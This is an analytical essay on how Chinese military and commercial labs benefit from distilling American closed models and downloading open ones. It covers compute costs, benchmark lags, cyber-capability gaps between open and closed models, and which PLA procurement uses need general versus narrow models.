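Researchers at the North University of China, which has close links to the weapons industry, used Claude 3 Haiku to generate training data for a text classifier. They proposed using the classifier for social media monitoring and content moderation. Anthropic told Reuters that it doesn't offer commercial access to Claude in China and monitors for violations.

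Cheung's citations for this case are mixed up. His note cites a paper about attacks on military command systems that use AI to interpret images. Judging by the titles, the right source is probably *Low-resource text new strategy classification in hardware-limited environments*, which he cites for a claim about watermarks. He cites the paper on watermarks for an experiment with commands hidden in images. His descriptions of these three papers need checking against the titles before they are repeated.

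A narrow model can sort posts into categories, and many models could have written the examples. Claude 3 Haiku was the smallest and cheapest of the Claude 3 models. Although Anthropic's ban didn't keep Claude's outputs away from a university with defence ties, the case doesn't show that the researchers needed Claude.

#### Copying the reasoning

Cheung told Reuters that military scientists were systematically capturing the reasoning steps of Western models. A 2024 paper from Xidian University and a counterterrorism laboratory of the People's Armed Police is a better example of this than the code summaries or the classifier, neither of which fits the description well. The researchers collected eight answers to each question from InstructGPT, a 2022 OpenAI model, and corrected the weaker ones by hand. They reported that training on the results "greatly improved" their model.

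Cheung also describes research on making distillation harder to detect. Since journals take a year or two to publish such work, he considers the papers a minimum estimate of what the military can do. That is fair, but we can't tell from the papers how far the military's abilities exceed that minimum.

### A closed teacher still needs a student

Distilling Claude or GPT requires a model to train on their answers. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax have their own, but a small laboratory usually can't pretrain one, so it downloads an open model. The s1 team did this when it trained an Alibaba model on answers from a closed Google model, and Unit 96941 also started from an open-source model. Reuters calls that model domestic, but if the unit copied Su and McMillan's choice of student model as well as their method, it was probably jam, a small American model pretrained on 52 million pieces of Java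 code.

Open and closed models are therefore not always competing explanations, because a military laboratory may need both. Commey's calculation includes distillation as an independent route to a substitute, but a builder needs a student model to train on the closed model's outputs. By 2024 several Chinese models could fill that role, so withholding Llama alone would not have closed the route.

A PLA unit can also gain some of Claude's skill without opening an account. A Chinese company can train its own base model on Claude's answers and publish the weights, which the unit can then download. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* treats this path into military systems as the main reason for the US government to act. One of the 2026 procurement notices called for both Kimi and MiniMax models, which come from the two companies with the most Claude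 traffic in Anthropic's count. No public evidence shows how much of those models' ability came from Claude.

Capability also moves from Chinese models to American ones. The American company behind the programming tool Cursor built its Composer 2 model on Moonshot's open Kimi K2.5, and admitted this after developers found Kimi's name in the model's internal label. Cursor trained the published weights further, which is fine-tuning, but Fudan University's *America’s “Adversarial Distillation” Crackdown and the Politics of Global AI Innovation* (2026) wrongly presents this as American distillation of a Chinese model. If Moonshot did train K2.5 on Claude's answers, some of the capability Cursor downloaded originally came from Claude.

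### Was distillation decisive?

Anthropic claims that the rapid advances of Chinese laboratories depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. Its evidence shows that the companies collected Claude's answers, but not how their models would have performed without them. Even Just Security, which favours sanctions, accepts that outsiders can't easily measure the gain.

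Mahmood's argument for distillation is indirect. Chinese models have stayed about seven months behind American ones since 2023, and he thinks independent innovation would be very unlikely to produce such a steady gap. Distillation would, because developers can't train on a model's outputs until that model is available. But published research, new generations of chips and engineers who change jobs could also keep one country a few months behind another.

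Mahmood estimates that DeepSeek's early distillation involved a few thousand examples, compared with millions of exchanges in the later campaigns. If distillation were the main force behind Chinese progress, an increase that large should have narrowed the gap with American models, but the lag has held steady. Mahmood could answer that distillation kept the gap from widening while export controls limited China's supply of chips. The steady lag is consistent with both explanations, and he concedes that it is hard to estimate how much distillation sped up Chinese progress.

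DeepSeek's R1-Zero is evidence against the strongest version of the claim, that Chinese developers could get strong reasoning only by copying it from closed American models. R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error, without a teacher model, although its base model, V3-Base, may have absorbed some ChatGPT text during pretraining.

Fudan University's article argues that distillation can't transfer a network's design or make it cheaper to run, and that Chinese laboratories have innovated most in these areas. This is true, but it answers only part of the accusation. DeepSeek's compressed attention explains why its models cost little to run, but it doesn't explain as well why a model is good at programming, one of the skills that Moonshot and MiniMax allegedly sought from Claude.

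Cheung concludes that the role of distilling Western models is "not decisive, but it is problematic". In his summary, he calls distillation "essential" to the rise of Chinese AI. The two statements are compatible if the second includes the ordinary practice of developers distilling their own models, as DeepSeek did with R1. He doesn't support either statement with a measurement.

Closed American models were probably not decisive for the leading laboratories' progress as a whole, because these laboratories pretrained their own base models, which account for much of a reasoning model's performance. Closed models may still have been decisive for particular skills. MiniMax is unlikely to have collected 13 million exchanges with Claude on programming and tool use if it could have produced equally good data as cheaply itself. To measure how much time this saved, someone would have to train the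 same base model with and without Claude's answers and compare the results. MiniMax could run that experiment but has little reason to publish it.

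## How much time and money did an open base save?

Downloading LLaMA-13B in 2023 saved a laboratory roughly $270,000 in training costs, which is a lot for a university team but almost nothing for a state. Meta's later models would have cost tens of millions of dollars to reproduce, but downloading them saved less time. Without LLaMA, a Chinese laboratory might have waited three to seven months in 2023 for an equally good open model. By late 2024, it would usually not have had to wait, because Chinese companies had already published models that matched all but Meta's largest.

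### What does a base cost to train?

The 6 in the rule of thumb for training computation, 6 × weights × tokens, is the number of operations per weight for each token. Two are the multiplication and addition that produce the network's output, and about four more go into working out how to adjust the weight. LLaMA-13B, the probable base of ChatBIT, trained on one trillion tokens, so its pretraining took about

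6 × 13 billion × 1 trillion = 7.8 × 10²² operations.

ChatBIT's makers fine-tuned on about 100,000 dialogue records. If each had 500 tokens, which is an assumption, the whole set held 50 million tokens, and one pass through it took

6 × 13 billion × 50 million = 3.9 × 10¹⁸ operations.

Fine-tuning therefore needed about 20,000 times less computation than pretraining. The factor of 6 and the 13 billion parameters appear in both calculations and cancel out, so the ratio is just one trillion tokens divided by 50 million. A model a thousand times smaller, trained on the same number of tokens at each stage, would give the same ratio, so a large ratio doesn't mean that the skipped pretraining was expensive.

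The LLaMA paper reports that this run took 135,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's A100s. That works out at about 160 trillion operations a second per chip, half of the A100's rated maximum, so the formula agrees well with the paper's figure. At $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $270,000. One pass of fine-tuning at the same speed would take seven chip-hours and cost $14. The $300 that LMSYS spent on Vicuna is a more realistic figure, since real teams go through their data several times and use the chips less efficiently.

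China's official defence budget for 2024 was about $230 billion, so the saving on LLaMA-13B was around a millionth of it. But a small laboratory can't draw on that whole budget, and it may have only a few chips. Training the model would take less than three days on a cluster of 2,048 A100s, like the one Meta used. On sixteen H100s, the number a PLA laboratory requested in May 2025, it would take between four and five months, if each chip managed 400 trillion operations a second. The open base saved a laboratory like that months of training, even though a ministry could easily have paid for a faster run.

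The sums are much larger for later models. Meta's model cards give the chip-hours for Llama 3.3 70B and Llama 3.1 405B, and DeepSeek's technical report gives them for V3.

| Model | Weights used per token | Training tokens | Operations | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B (2023) | 13 billion | 1 trillion | 7.8 × 10²² | 135,000 (A100) | $0.27 million |
| Llama 3.3 70B (2024) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | 7.0 million (H100) | $14 million |
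| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁵ | 30.8 million (H100) | $62 million |
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 2.8 million (H800) | $5.6 million |

The $2 an hour is what DeepSeek assumed it would pay to rent an H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower connections between chips. A buyer under American export controls may have to pay much more, or may not find enough chips at any price. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 H800s. Even if those chips were as fast as Meta's, they would take about 21 months to repeat the training of Llama 3.1 405B.

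A rival would only have to match the quality of Meta's model by the cheapest available method, though, not repeat Meta's run. DeepSeek-V3 beat Llama 3.1 405B on most of the tests in DeepSeek's report and took about one-eleventh of the chip-hours to train. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that four later Chinese models, Qwen3-235B, GLM-4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.5, each took between 4 and 6 × 10²⁴ operations to train, less than a sixth of what Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. All four came out at least a year after Meta's model. A Llama model would therefore cost less to replace the longer it has been available.

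The table also leaves out a lot of spending. Meta's four LLaMA models took 1.8 million chip-hours in their final training runs, but the company estimates that it used 2,048 chips for about five months to develop them. That is roughly 7.5 million chip-hours, more than four times as many, which would cost $15 million at the same price. DeepSeek also excludes earlier research and trial runs from its $5.6 million figure. If Meta's ratio also held for Llama 3.1 405B, its development would have cost about $260 million before salaries and data, which fits the estimate by Bengio and colleagues that a leading system costs hundreds of millions.

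An open base saves a builder these sums only if the builder would otherwise have trained its own. Without LLaMA, ChatBIT's makers would more likely have downloaded another free model, so LLaMA would have saved them time or given them a better model, but would not have saved them the cost of pretraining.

### How long was the wait for a Chinese equivalent?

The table pairs each of the main Llama releases with an early Chinese open model that scored at least as well on the same test. MMLU-Pro is a harder version of MMLU, with up to ten answer choices per question instead of four. The scores come from the developers' own reports, and the Chinese model's score is listed second. Another Chinese model may have matched the Llama score sooner, so the true waits for a match could be shorter.

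| Llama model | Chinese model | Test and scores | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-13B, 24 February 2023 | Baichuan-13B, 11 July 2023 | MMLU: 46.9, 51.6 | 137 days |
| LLaMA-65B, 24 February 2023 | Qwen-14B, 25 September 2023 | MMLU: 63.4, 66.3 | 213 days |
| Llama 2 70B, 18 July 2023 | Yi-34B, 6 November 2023 | MMLU: 68.9, 76.3 | 111 days |
| Llama 3 70B, 18 April 2024 | Qwen1.5-110B, 25 April 2024 | MMLU: 79.5, 80.4 | 7 days |
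| Llama 3.1 405B, 23 July 2024 | DeepSeek-V3, 26 December 2024 | MMLU-Pro: 73.3, 75.9 | 156 days |
| Llama 3.3 70B, 6 December 2024 | Qwen2.5-72B, 19 September 2024 | MMLU-Pro: 68.9, 71.1 | None (Qwen came 78 days earlier) |

For models of about 70 billion weights, the wait fell from seven months to zero in less than two years. Alibaba released Qwen1.5-110B a week after Llama 3 70B came out, and can't have built it on Meta's model because nobody could pretrain or substantially rework a model of that size in a week. Llama 3.1 405B is an exception because Meta had used far more computation to train it than any Chinese company had used for an open model. It was also hard to use, since it takes up 810 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight. None of the Chinese military projects in the published papers is known to have used it.

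DeepSeek V3 was a strong replacement when it was released. SemiAnalysis, a chip and AI research firm, gave it an average score of 94.1 across four tests, against 95.5 for OpenAI's GPT-4o, then a leading closed model.

The ChatBIT paper came out in June 2024, eleven months after Baichuan-13B. LLaMA therefore saved ChatBIT's developers time only if they started in the first half of 2023, before Baichuan-13B was available. Measured by the time between the two models' releases, the saving was at most four and a half months.

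Exam scores are an imperfect guide to when a substitute was good enough. MMLU is in English, which favours Meta's models. On Chinese exam questions, Qwen-7B scored nearly twice as high as the Llama 2 model of the same size, so a team that worked in Chinese could often have switched earlier than the table suggests. But exam-style training data can inflate scores. Yi-34B beat a Llama model twice its size on MMLU, though it probably wasn't as far ahead at everything else.

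The biggest assumption is that the Chinese models would have appeared on the same dates without Llama. Baichuan was founded in April 2023 and released its first model two months later, using LLaMA's network design. Like 01.AI, it probably owed some of that speed to Llama's design and software. If the company had needed four more months without LLaMA, a laboratory would have waited eight and a half months for Baichuan-13B instead of four and a half, and the estimate of the time saved would nearly double. The four months are only an illustration, because there is no good way to measure this delay.

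Other available models put some limit on the saving. Tsinghua University and Zhipu published GLM-130B in August 2022, six months before LLaMA, and it scored 44.8 on MMLU, only two points below LLaMA-13B. It had ten times as many weights, so most laboratories would have struggled to run it, but its makers clearly could train a large model without Meta's help. Builders could also use models from outside China and the United States. Falcon-40B, released by a state research institute in Abu Dhabi in May 2023, scored 55.4 in Meta's own comparison, well above LLaMA-13B. The lower estimate of three months is based on Falcon-40B.

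By 2024, losing Llama would probably have caused a shorter delay, because Alibaba and DeepSeek had their own training software, data and experienced engineers. However, some of those engineers may have learned their skills by working with Llama, and the later dates in the table don't reflect that benefit.

### Did Chinese progress slow after Llama 4?

Meta released Llama 4 on 5 April 2025. In the company's own comparison, its Maverick model scored 80.5 on MMLU-Pro, while a DeepSeek model released twelve days earlier scored 81.2. After that, American open models fell behind Chinese ones. *Open Language Models*, a guest lecture at Harvard (Lambert, 2026), lists eight key open-weight releases from 2023 and 2024, four of them from Meta, and ten from January 2025 to August 2026. Nine of those ten were Chinese, and the only American one was OpenAI's gpt-oss. Meta offered Muse Spark, its April 2026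 model, only through a service and did not publish its weights.

This resembles a natural experiment. If Chinese laboratories needed a steady supply of better American weights, their progress should have stalled when that supply ended.

Chinese models kept improving. Epoch AI combines many tests into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), on which GPT-5 scores 150. DeepSeek's May 2025 update of R1 scored 142.2, and Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 in April 2026. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, at 140.8, was already weaker than the R1 update when it came out in August 2025, so it can't explain much of the rise. When CAISI, the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it found the model the most capable from any Chinese developer and noted that a growing number of Chinese companies were working at that level.

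It is harder to tell whether Chinese progress slowed a little. From April 2025 to April 2026, the best closed American score in Epoch's data rose by about 12 points, from 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 to 159.4 for GPT-5.5 Pro. The Chinese rise of 9.4 points took eleven months. The Chinese score therefore rose by about 0.9 points a month and the American score by about 1.0, but this difference means little when each score is uncertain by several points.

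Studies disagree on whether the lag between open and closed models is shrinking. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag from the date a closed model first matched each new open model's score. R1 was 130 days behind at its release in January 2025, Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in July 2026, and Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November. By this measure, the Chinese laboratories were catching up. But *How far behind are open models?*, a post on the forum LessWrong that analyses 17 tests, finds that the gap was smallest around the release of R1. Epoch's average lag also rose slightly, from three months in an earlier estimate to four months for the period since January 2026.

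Even a growing gap would not show that Chinese progress had slowed, because American companies, which had far more hardware, may have sped up. Since 2022, 72% of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States and about 10% to China, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

Any of several other changes could have hidden a slowdown by making up for the loss of good American weights. DeepSeek published its recipe for training reasoning models in January 2025, just before American open models fell behind, and every laboratory could use it. Chinese companies were also borrowing designs from one another, and three of them were collecting answers from Claude on a large scale.

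A deeper flaw in the experiment is that American open models "fell behind" partly because Chinese ones had improved so much, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the American lag on Chinese progress. The weights that Meta had already published also remained available. The period after Llama 4 is good evidence that Chinese laboratories no longer needed new American releases by 2025, but it is little evidence of how much they needed the first ones in 2023, when they had more to learn.

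### How far behind the frontier are they now?

The gap between Chinese models and the best closed models gives a rough idea of how much a new American open release could still help Chinese developers. If an American company published its best model tomorrow, they would save about as much time as they would have needed to reach that level themselves. They would gain very little from a model weaker than their own, such as Ergo, the best American open model, which Amazon released on 1 December 2026. Raschka reports that Ergo scored 323 on the Artificial Analysis Progress Index, compared with 337 for the Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro. Claude Fable 5.2, the leading closed model, scored 368.

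Recent estimates of the gap between Chinese and American models run from three to eight months. Epoch AI has compared the two countries' models since 2023. CAISI (2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and put it about eight months behind. CAISI (2026) then found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, was about as capable as an American model from December 2025. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) uses data from the evaluator METR on the length of tasks a model can complete, measured by how long they would take a person.

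| Source | What it compares | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models, average since 2023 | 7 months (range 4–14) |
| Epoch AI | Open and closed models, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the American frontier, April 2026 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 and its closest American equivalent, June 2026 | 6 months |
| Mozilla | Open and closed models, by length of task, September 2026 | 4.4 months |
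| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro and closed models, 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

The estimate of V4's lag depends most on the choice of test. DeepSeek's own results suggest that V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI chose its tests in advance and included some that DeepSeek could not have seen. V4 scored close to GPT-5.5 on familiar public tests, with 90% against 96% on GPQA Diamond and 96% each on a set of Princeton competition problems. On PortBench, a private test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. On a non-public set of ARC-AGI-2's abstract puzzles, they scored 46% and 79%. *How far behind are open models?* finds the same pattern across many models, with a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune a model for public tests, deliberately or not, so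 the private results are probably a better guide to how it would perform on new problems.

CAISI combines its tests with a method from school examinations. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of success is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ))).

It then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, and converts them to a scale on which each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and V4 scored 800, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 solves half the time. The eight-month lag is large by this measure, even though the two models score almost the same on the mathematics tests.

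An open model's lag also depends on when it is measured, because it grows by a day every day until a better open model replaces it. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out and 93 days behind 29 days later, on 3 December. Kimi K3 was 95 days, or about three months, behind at release, and K3.1 Pro followed about 100 days later. If no other open model overtook K3 in between, the lag grew to about 195 days and averaged 145, or nearly five months. Epoch's four months is an average over time, so it should be longer than most of the lags that Raschka measures at release.

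Raschka's lags also jump, because he counts back to the release date of a particular closed model. If an open model slightly outscores one closed model, he has to count from the next one that matches it, which may be months newer. All of these estimates are based on public releases. As Raschka points out, a company may have reached the same score earlier with a model it kept private, in which case the true lag behind American laboratories is longer.

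The estimates differ partly because they cover different periods. Epoch's estimate of a seven-month gap for Chinese models includes the early years, when the gap reached 14 months, while its four-month estimate covers only 2026. Both can be right, since the best open models in 2026 were mostly Chinese.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) seems to contradict all of this. It describes the gap between the best American and Chinese models as having "closed almost completely", and according to Business Today (2026), it put Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026. But a 2.7% lead might take anywhere from a few weeks to most of a year to make up, depending on how the scale works and how fast scores are rising. CAISI found an eight-month gap only a month later.

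By Mozilla's measure, closed models could handle tasks 1.74 times as long as open models could, and the length they could handle doubled every 5.5 months. Open models were therefore about 4.4 months behind, since 2^(4.4/5.5) is about 1.74. Mozilla, which promotes open models, also found that they were improving faster, with their task length doubling every 3.9 months. If both rates held, open models would catch up in about eleven months, but small errors in either rate would change that date a lot.

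### Is the gap smallest in cyber tasks?

In the foreword to their joint report, the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China argue that it is no longer safe to assume Chinese models are six months behind, particularly in cybersecurity. There is good evidence that the gap in cybersecurity narrowed in 2026, but little evidence that it narrowed more there than in other fields.

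The best record of the gap between open and closed models over time is *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking weak encryption. GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models released four months before it, and DeepSeek V4 Pro matched one released five months before it. On a longer test, a simulated attack on a company network, GLM-5.2 got as far as a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. In the institute's tests of open models from January to September 2025, the gap had been six to ten months.

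The institute treats the network result as weaker evidence because it has only a few such simulations. It also thinks its tests slightly underestimate the open models' abilities, since its staff did not try to get the best performance from each model.

CAISI's assessment of GLM-5.2 is the most useful result for comparing the lag across subjects, because the same agency tested the same model both overall and on cyber tasks. The model was similar overall to GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar on cyber tasks to Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026. Its lag at release was therefore about six months overall and four months in cyber. This is only one model, however, and the two-month difference could partly reflect when American companies happened to release theirs.

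Epoch's figures appear to show the opposite. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* gives a longer lag for cyber than Epoch's general average of four months, but it measured the lag in October 2026, two months after Zhipu released the leading open model, GLM-5.3. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart 2026) gives GLM-5.3 a score of 160, between GPT-5.4 from March (157) and GPT-5.5 from April (162), so the model was only four or five months behind when it came out in August. That is close to the British estimate. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some of the cyber scores are based on only a few tests.

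No group has used the same method to track both cyber and other skills since 2025, so no one has shown that the gap narrowed most in cyber. CAISI's estimate of the overall gap also fell, from eight months for V4 Pro in April to six for GLM-5.2 in June, so some of the narrowing was general.

The size of the gap also depends on how hard the cyber tasks are. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) found K3 well below the American frontier. One test used 41 known flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs web pages' code. The strongest models turned about 20 of them into attacks that could run any code the attacker chose. K3 did this with none, although it got further through the earlier steps than GLM-5.2. In the simulated company network, K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the best American models step 28.5. Closed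 models had improved by an unusually large amount in April, and K3 had not caught up.

Open models have matched some cyber capabilities of leading closed models within about five months. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, report that GLM-5.3 could build complete attacks on its own, which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had been the first to do five months earlier. Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Zhipu, and Epoch's index still puts GLM-5.3 five points below Mythos Preview. In December, UK AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reported that Moonshot's model matched Anthropic's on three new simulated networks with stronger defences. Moonshot had published the weights in November, five months after Claude Mythos 5 was released. The institute concluded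 that the gap between open and closed models had "broadly held" since July, while open models had become more capable.

A gap of that size leaves little time to repair software. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. The model identified the flaws from fixes that Firefox's developers had written but that had not yet reached users.

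## Which military uses need a general model?

Software that finds and tracks targets rarely needs a general model. Most of the targeting tools that the PLA sought in 2023 and 2024 could run on narrow models, each built for one kind of task. General models are more useful for reading, planning, programming and operating other software. Proposals to restrict only general models would therefore leave the models closest to weapons open.

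### Proposals to close only general models

*Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, describes a narrow model as one deliberately trained for a task or a small set of tasks, such as recognising images or playing chess. A general model can also do many things that nobody explicitly trained it to do. Aguirre wants to cap the computation used for the most powerful systems, and he expects what he calls "Tool AI" to remain an enormous industry under such caps.

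The *Frontier AI Regulation Blueprint* from AI:FAR, a research programme at Cambridge University, comes closest to requiring that a model be specialised before it can be openly released. A developer would design its training so that the model specialised in an agreed field, submit the plan to an outside audit and register it with a regulator. The developer would then have exclusive use of the model for a period, after which auditors would assess the risk again. The model would be released as open source if it passed, or taken over by a national body or an international consortium if it failed.

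In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a treaty that would restrict training instead of publication. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants to stop the development of AI that could destroy humanity. Their draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors, and smaller runs would need none. The treaty's technical body could exempt uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the 10²⁴ limit. Scher and colleagues class image recognition and spellcheck as "obviously-safe".

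Other proposals set tiers by a model's safety or ability. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) would tie the degree of openness to demonstrated safety. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* recommends stricter conditions for more advanced systems and suggests that developers might one day share some weights only with verified recipients. ControlAI, a campaign group, wants a regulator to license frontier models trained with more than certain amounts of computation.

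Treaty proposals commonly use training computation as the dividing line. According to *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of such proposals, experts prefer it to the number of weights because it is easier to monitor. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before it is trained. But computation measures how much training a model has had, and a small model can still be general.

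That weakness supports the main objection to any open tier, which is that models with general ability will end up in it. The blogger Zvi argues in *AI #179 Part 2* that a law can't both let anyone publish any open model and deal with catastrophic risks such as cyberattacks. He is objecting to a blanket exemption for open models, and a tier for narrow or small models avoids that objection only if those models lack general ability.

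Recent models suggest that it won't. Raffel, in *small personalized language models as a meaningful step*, points out that Alibaba's open Qwen3.6 35B-A3B scores about the same as Claude Sonnet 4.5 on one index of general ability, though he calls such indexes imperfect. The Qwen model has 35 billion weights but uses only 3 billion for each token. If Alibaba trained it on 36 trillion tokens, as it did Qwen3, pretraining took about

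6 × 3 billion × 36 trillion = 6.5 × 10²³ operations,

which is below MIRI's ban. Scher and colleagues expect this kind of erosion. They cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a run just under the limit could match one that would have needed 27 times as much computation at the start. For this reason their treaty would also restrict research into better training methods.

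AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* opposes such limits but concedes that the most advanced models may carry unfamiliar risks and that open versions are easier to misuse.

### What did the PLA ask for?

The broadest public evidence is *China's Military AI Wish List* (Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul, 2026), a CSET study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement notices from 2023 and 2024. The team used keywords and a language model to find and translate the notices, then reviewed a large subset by hand. They didn't count notices by task, because many were vague or covered several tasks, so the study doesn't establish which use was most common. The notices also leave out classified purchases, and the team found no requests for major weapons systems.

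The table sorts the study's examples into six uses. The last column is inferred from each task, because the study rarely specifies what kind of model the buyer wanted.

| Use | Examples of what the PLA sought | Would a narrow model suffice? |
|---|---|---|
| Perception and tracking | Recognising camouflaged people, ships and underwater objects; following at least 350 vehicles at once | Yes |
| Data fusion | Combining satellite, radar and video data on one target; combining video, speech, text and code | Yes for sensor data, probably not for mixed documents |
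| Decision support | Predicting unrest and the course of political events; helping commanders plan a response | Only for parts of the job |
| Language work | Translating Ukrainian and English; searching recordings; producing weekly and monthly reports | Yes for translation, less so for reports |
| Cyber operations | Detecting intrusions; luring and tracing attackers; choosing countermeasures | Yes for detection, probably not for planning or writing attacks |
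| Control of unmanned groups | Controlling more than 80 aircraft at once over more than 200 miles | Yes for movement, less so for interpreting orders |

American doctrine divides targeting into six steps: finding a target, fixing its location and identity, tracking it, choosing a weapon and the timing, attacking, and assessing the damage. Most of the PLA's targeting notices concerned the first three, and a few concerned damage assessment. In these steps the software receives an image or a sonar recording and returns a label, a position or a measurement. A narrow model suits this work because it can be small and fast, and engineers can measure its error rate before anyone relies on it. One buyer of a face-recognition system, for example, specified up to 97% accuracy on faces photographed at a 60-degree angle.

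Some of these notices may be less aggressive than they sound. The Chinese word for "target" can also mean any object that software is meant to detect. Probasco and colleagues also included some notices without being sure that they involved AI. In the notices about tracking satellites, "algorithm" may have meant ordinary orbital mechanics.

Combining sensor data is also mostly narrow work. The software has to decide whether a radar echo and a shape in a satellite image come from the same ship, and engineers were solving such problems with statistics long before chatbots. But one buyer wanted "large foundation models" to work together on video, images, speech, text and code from news and government sources. Narrow models could transcribe the speech and label the images, but something more general would have to work out how all this material was related.

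Decision support is the military use that most clearly needs a general model. The PLA wanted systems that would read news, social media and business data, predict social unrest and political tension, and help commanders plan a response to "major international and domestic events". The buyers couldn't list those events in advance, so they couldn't train a separate model for each. The PLA also wanted to forecast tides, currents, waves and fog, but narrow models would be enough for that. Probasco and colleagues think the PLA is especially interested in decision support because it distrusts the judgement of its own officers.

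Psychological operations would need both general and narrow models. One buyer wanted a "deepfake" system that would collect video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages and put new faces on people in videos. Narrow image and voice models can do the faking. Another buyer wanted a language model to gather information from across the internet and analyse the people an influence campaign might target, which requires understanding what they write about any subject.

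Much of what the PLA sought for cyber operations was routine network monitoring, which existing security software can already do in part. It also sought a more ambitious platform that would trace intruders and generate defensive plans based on their past behaviour. These notices probably understate what the PLA would ask for now, because they date from before models could build complete attacks on their own. A size limit might not keep such abilities out of the open tier. *'Dangerous' AI Models Are Coming No Matter What* reports that models from before the latest generation could already help find and exploit flaws when paired with well-designed supporting software. The security researcher Bruce Schneier includes smaller open models in that trend.

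The system for 80 aircraft would need fast, dependable communications and control. Another buyer wanted support for deep reinforcement learning, which can train a narrow model to steer. A large language model would respond too slowly to steer and would be more useful for interpreting orders.

### Image models for drones and ships

Narrow models can handle some military tasks, as two projects that Reuters reviewed in the report carried by AsiaOne show. In 2024, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology used distillation to shrink an image-processing model until it could run on a drone. The drone could analyse live video and support navigation and targeting decisions after losing contact with its operators. In a 2026 study, researchers at the Academy of Military Science used the same technique to run a target-recognition model on tactical hardware. They tested it in simulated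 maritime operations with drones, ships and unmanned submarines.

Both projects are research, however, and a recogniser that works in simulation may fail at sea, where spray, glare and camouflage change what the cameras record.

Reuters doesn't name the vision model that either team started from, so it is unclear whether they used open models or who developed them. Engineers often build image recognisers from published networks, though that doesn't show that either team did. Such networks include YOLO, which American researchers introduced, and ResNet, which came from Microsoft's laboratory in Beijing.

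In any case, such a base is cheap to replace. ResNet-50, a standard version from 2015, has about 25 million weights. Its usual training set contains 1.28 million images, and training shows it each image about 90 times. At roughly 24 billion operations per showing, the total is

1.28 million × 90 × 24 billion = 2.8 × 10¹⁸ operations.

One high-end chip can complete this training run in about a day, using less than 1/3,000 of the compute at which MIRI's inspectors would get involved. If every open vision model disappeared, a military laboratory could train another. Collecting labelled pictures of foreign warships would be harder, but the laboratory would need those with or without an open model.

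### The models closest to targeting

A rule that required general models to be closed but let narrow ones stay open would therefore do little about the first steps of targeting. It would mainly affect intelligence analysis, planning, programming and agents (systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision). Losing these would still hurt a military, because someone has to decide which of the recognised ships matter. But the rule would do little to stop Chinese drones from choosing their own targets, so fear of such drones is not a good reason to support it.

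Scher and colleagues call image recognition safe because it won't lead to superintelligence, and they are not trying to stop ordinary military software, so this does not contradict their position. It is a problem for restriction advocates who cite the PLA's targeting work as a reason to close general models.

Closing narrow military models as well would be hard without closing civilian ones. Probasco and colleagues note that software for tracking fish migrations overlaps with software for detecting undersea vehicles, and that seabed maps are useful to both environmental researchers and navies. A regulator that examined only the model might not be able to tell which use its developer intended.

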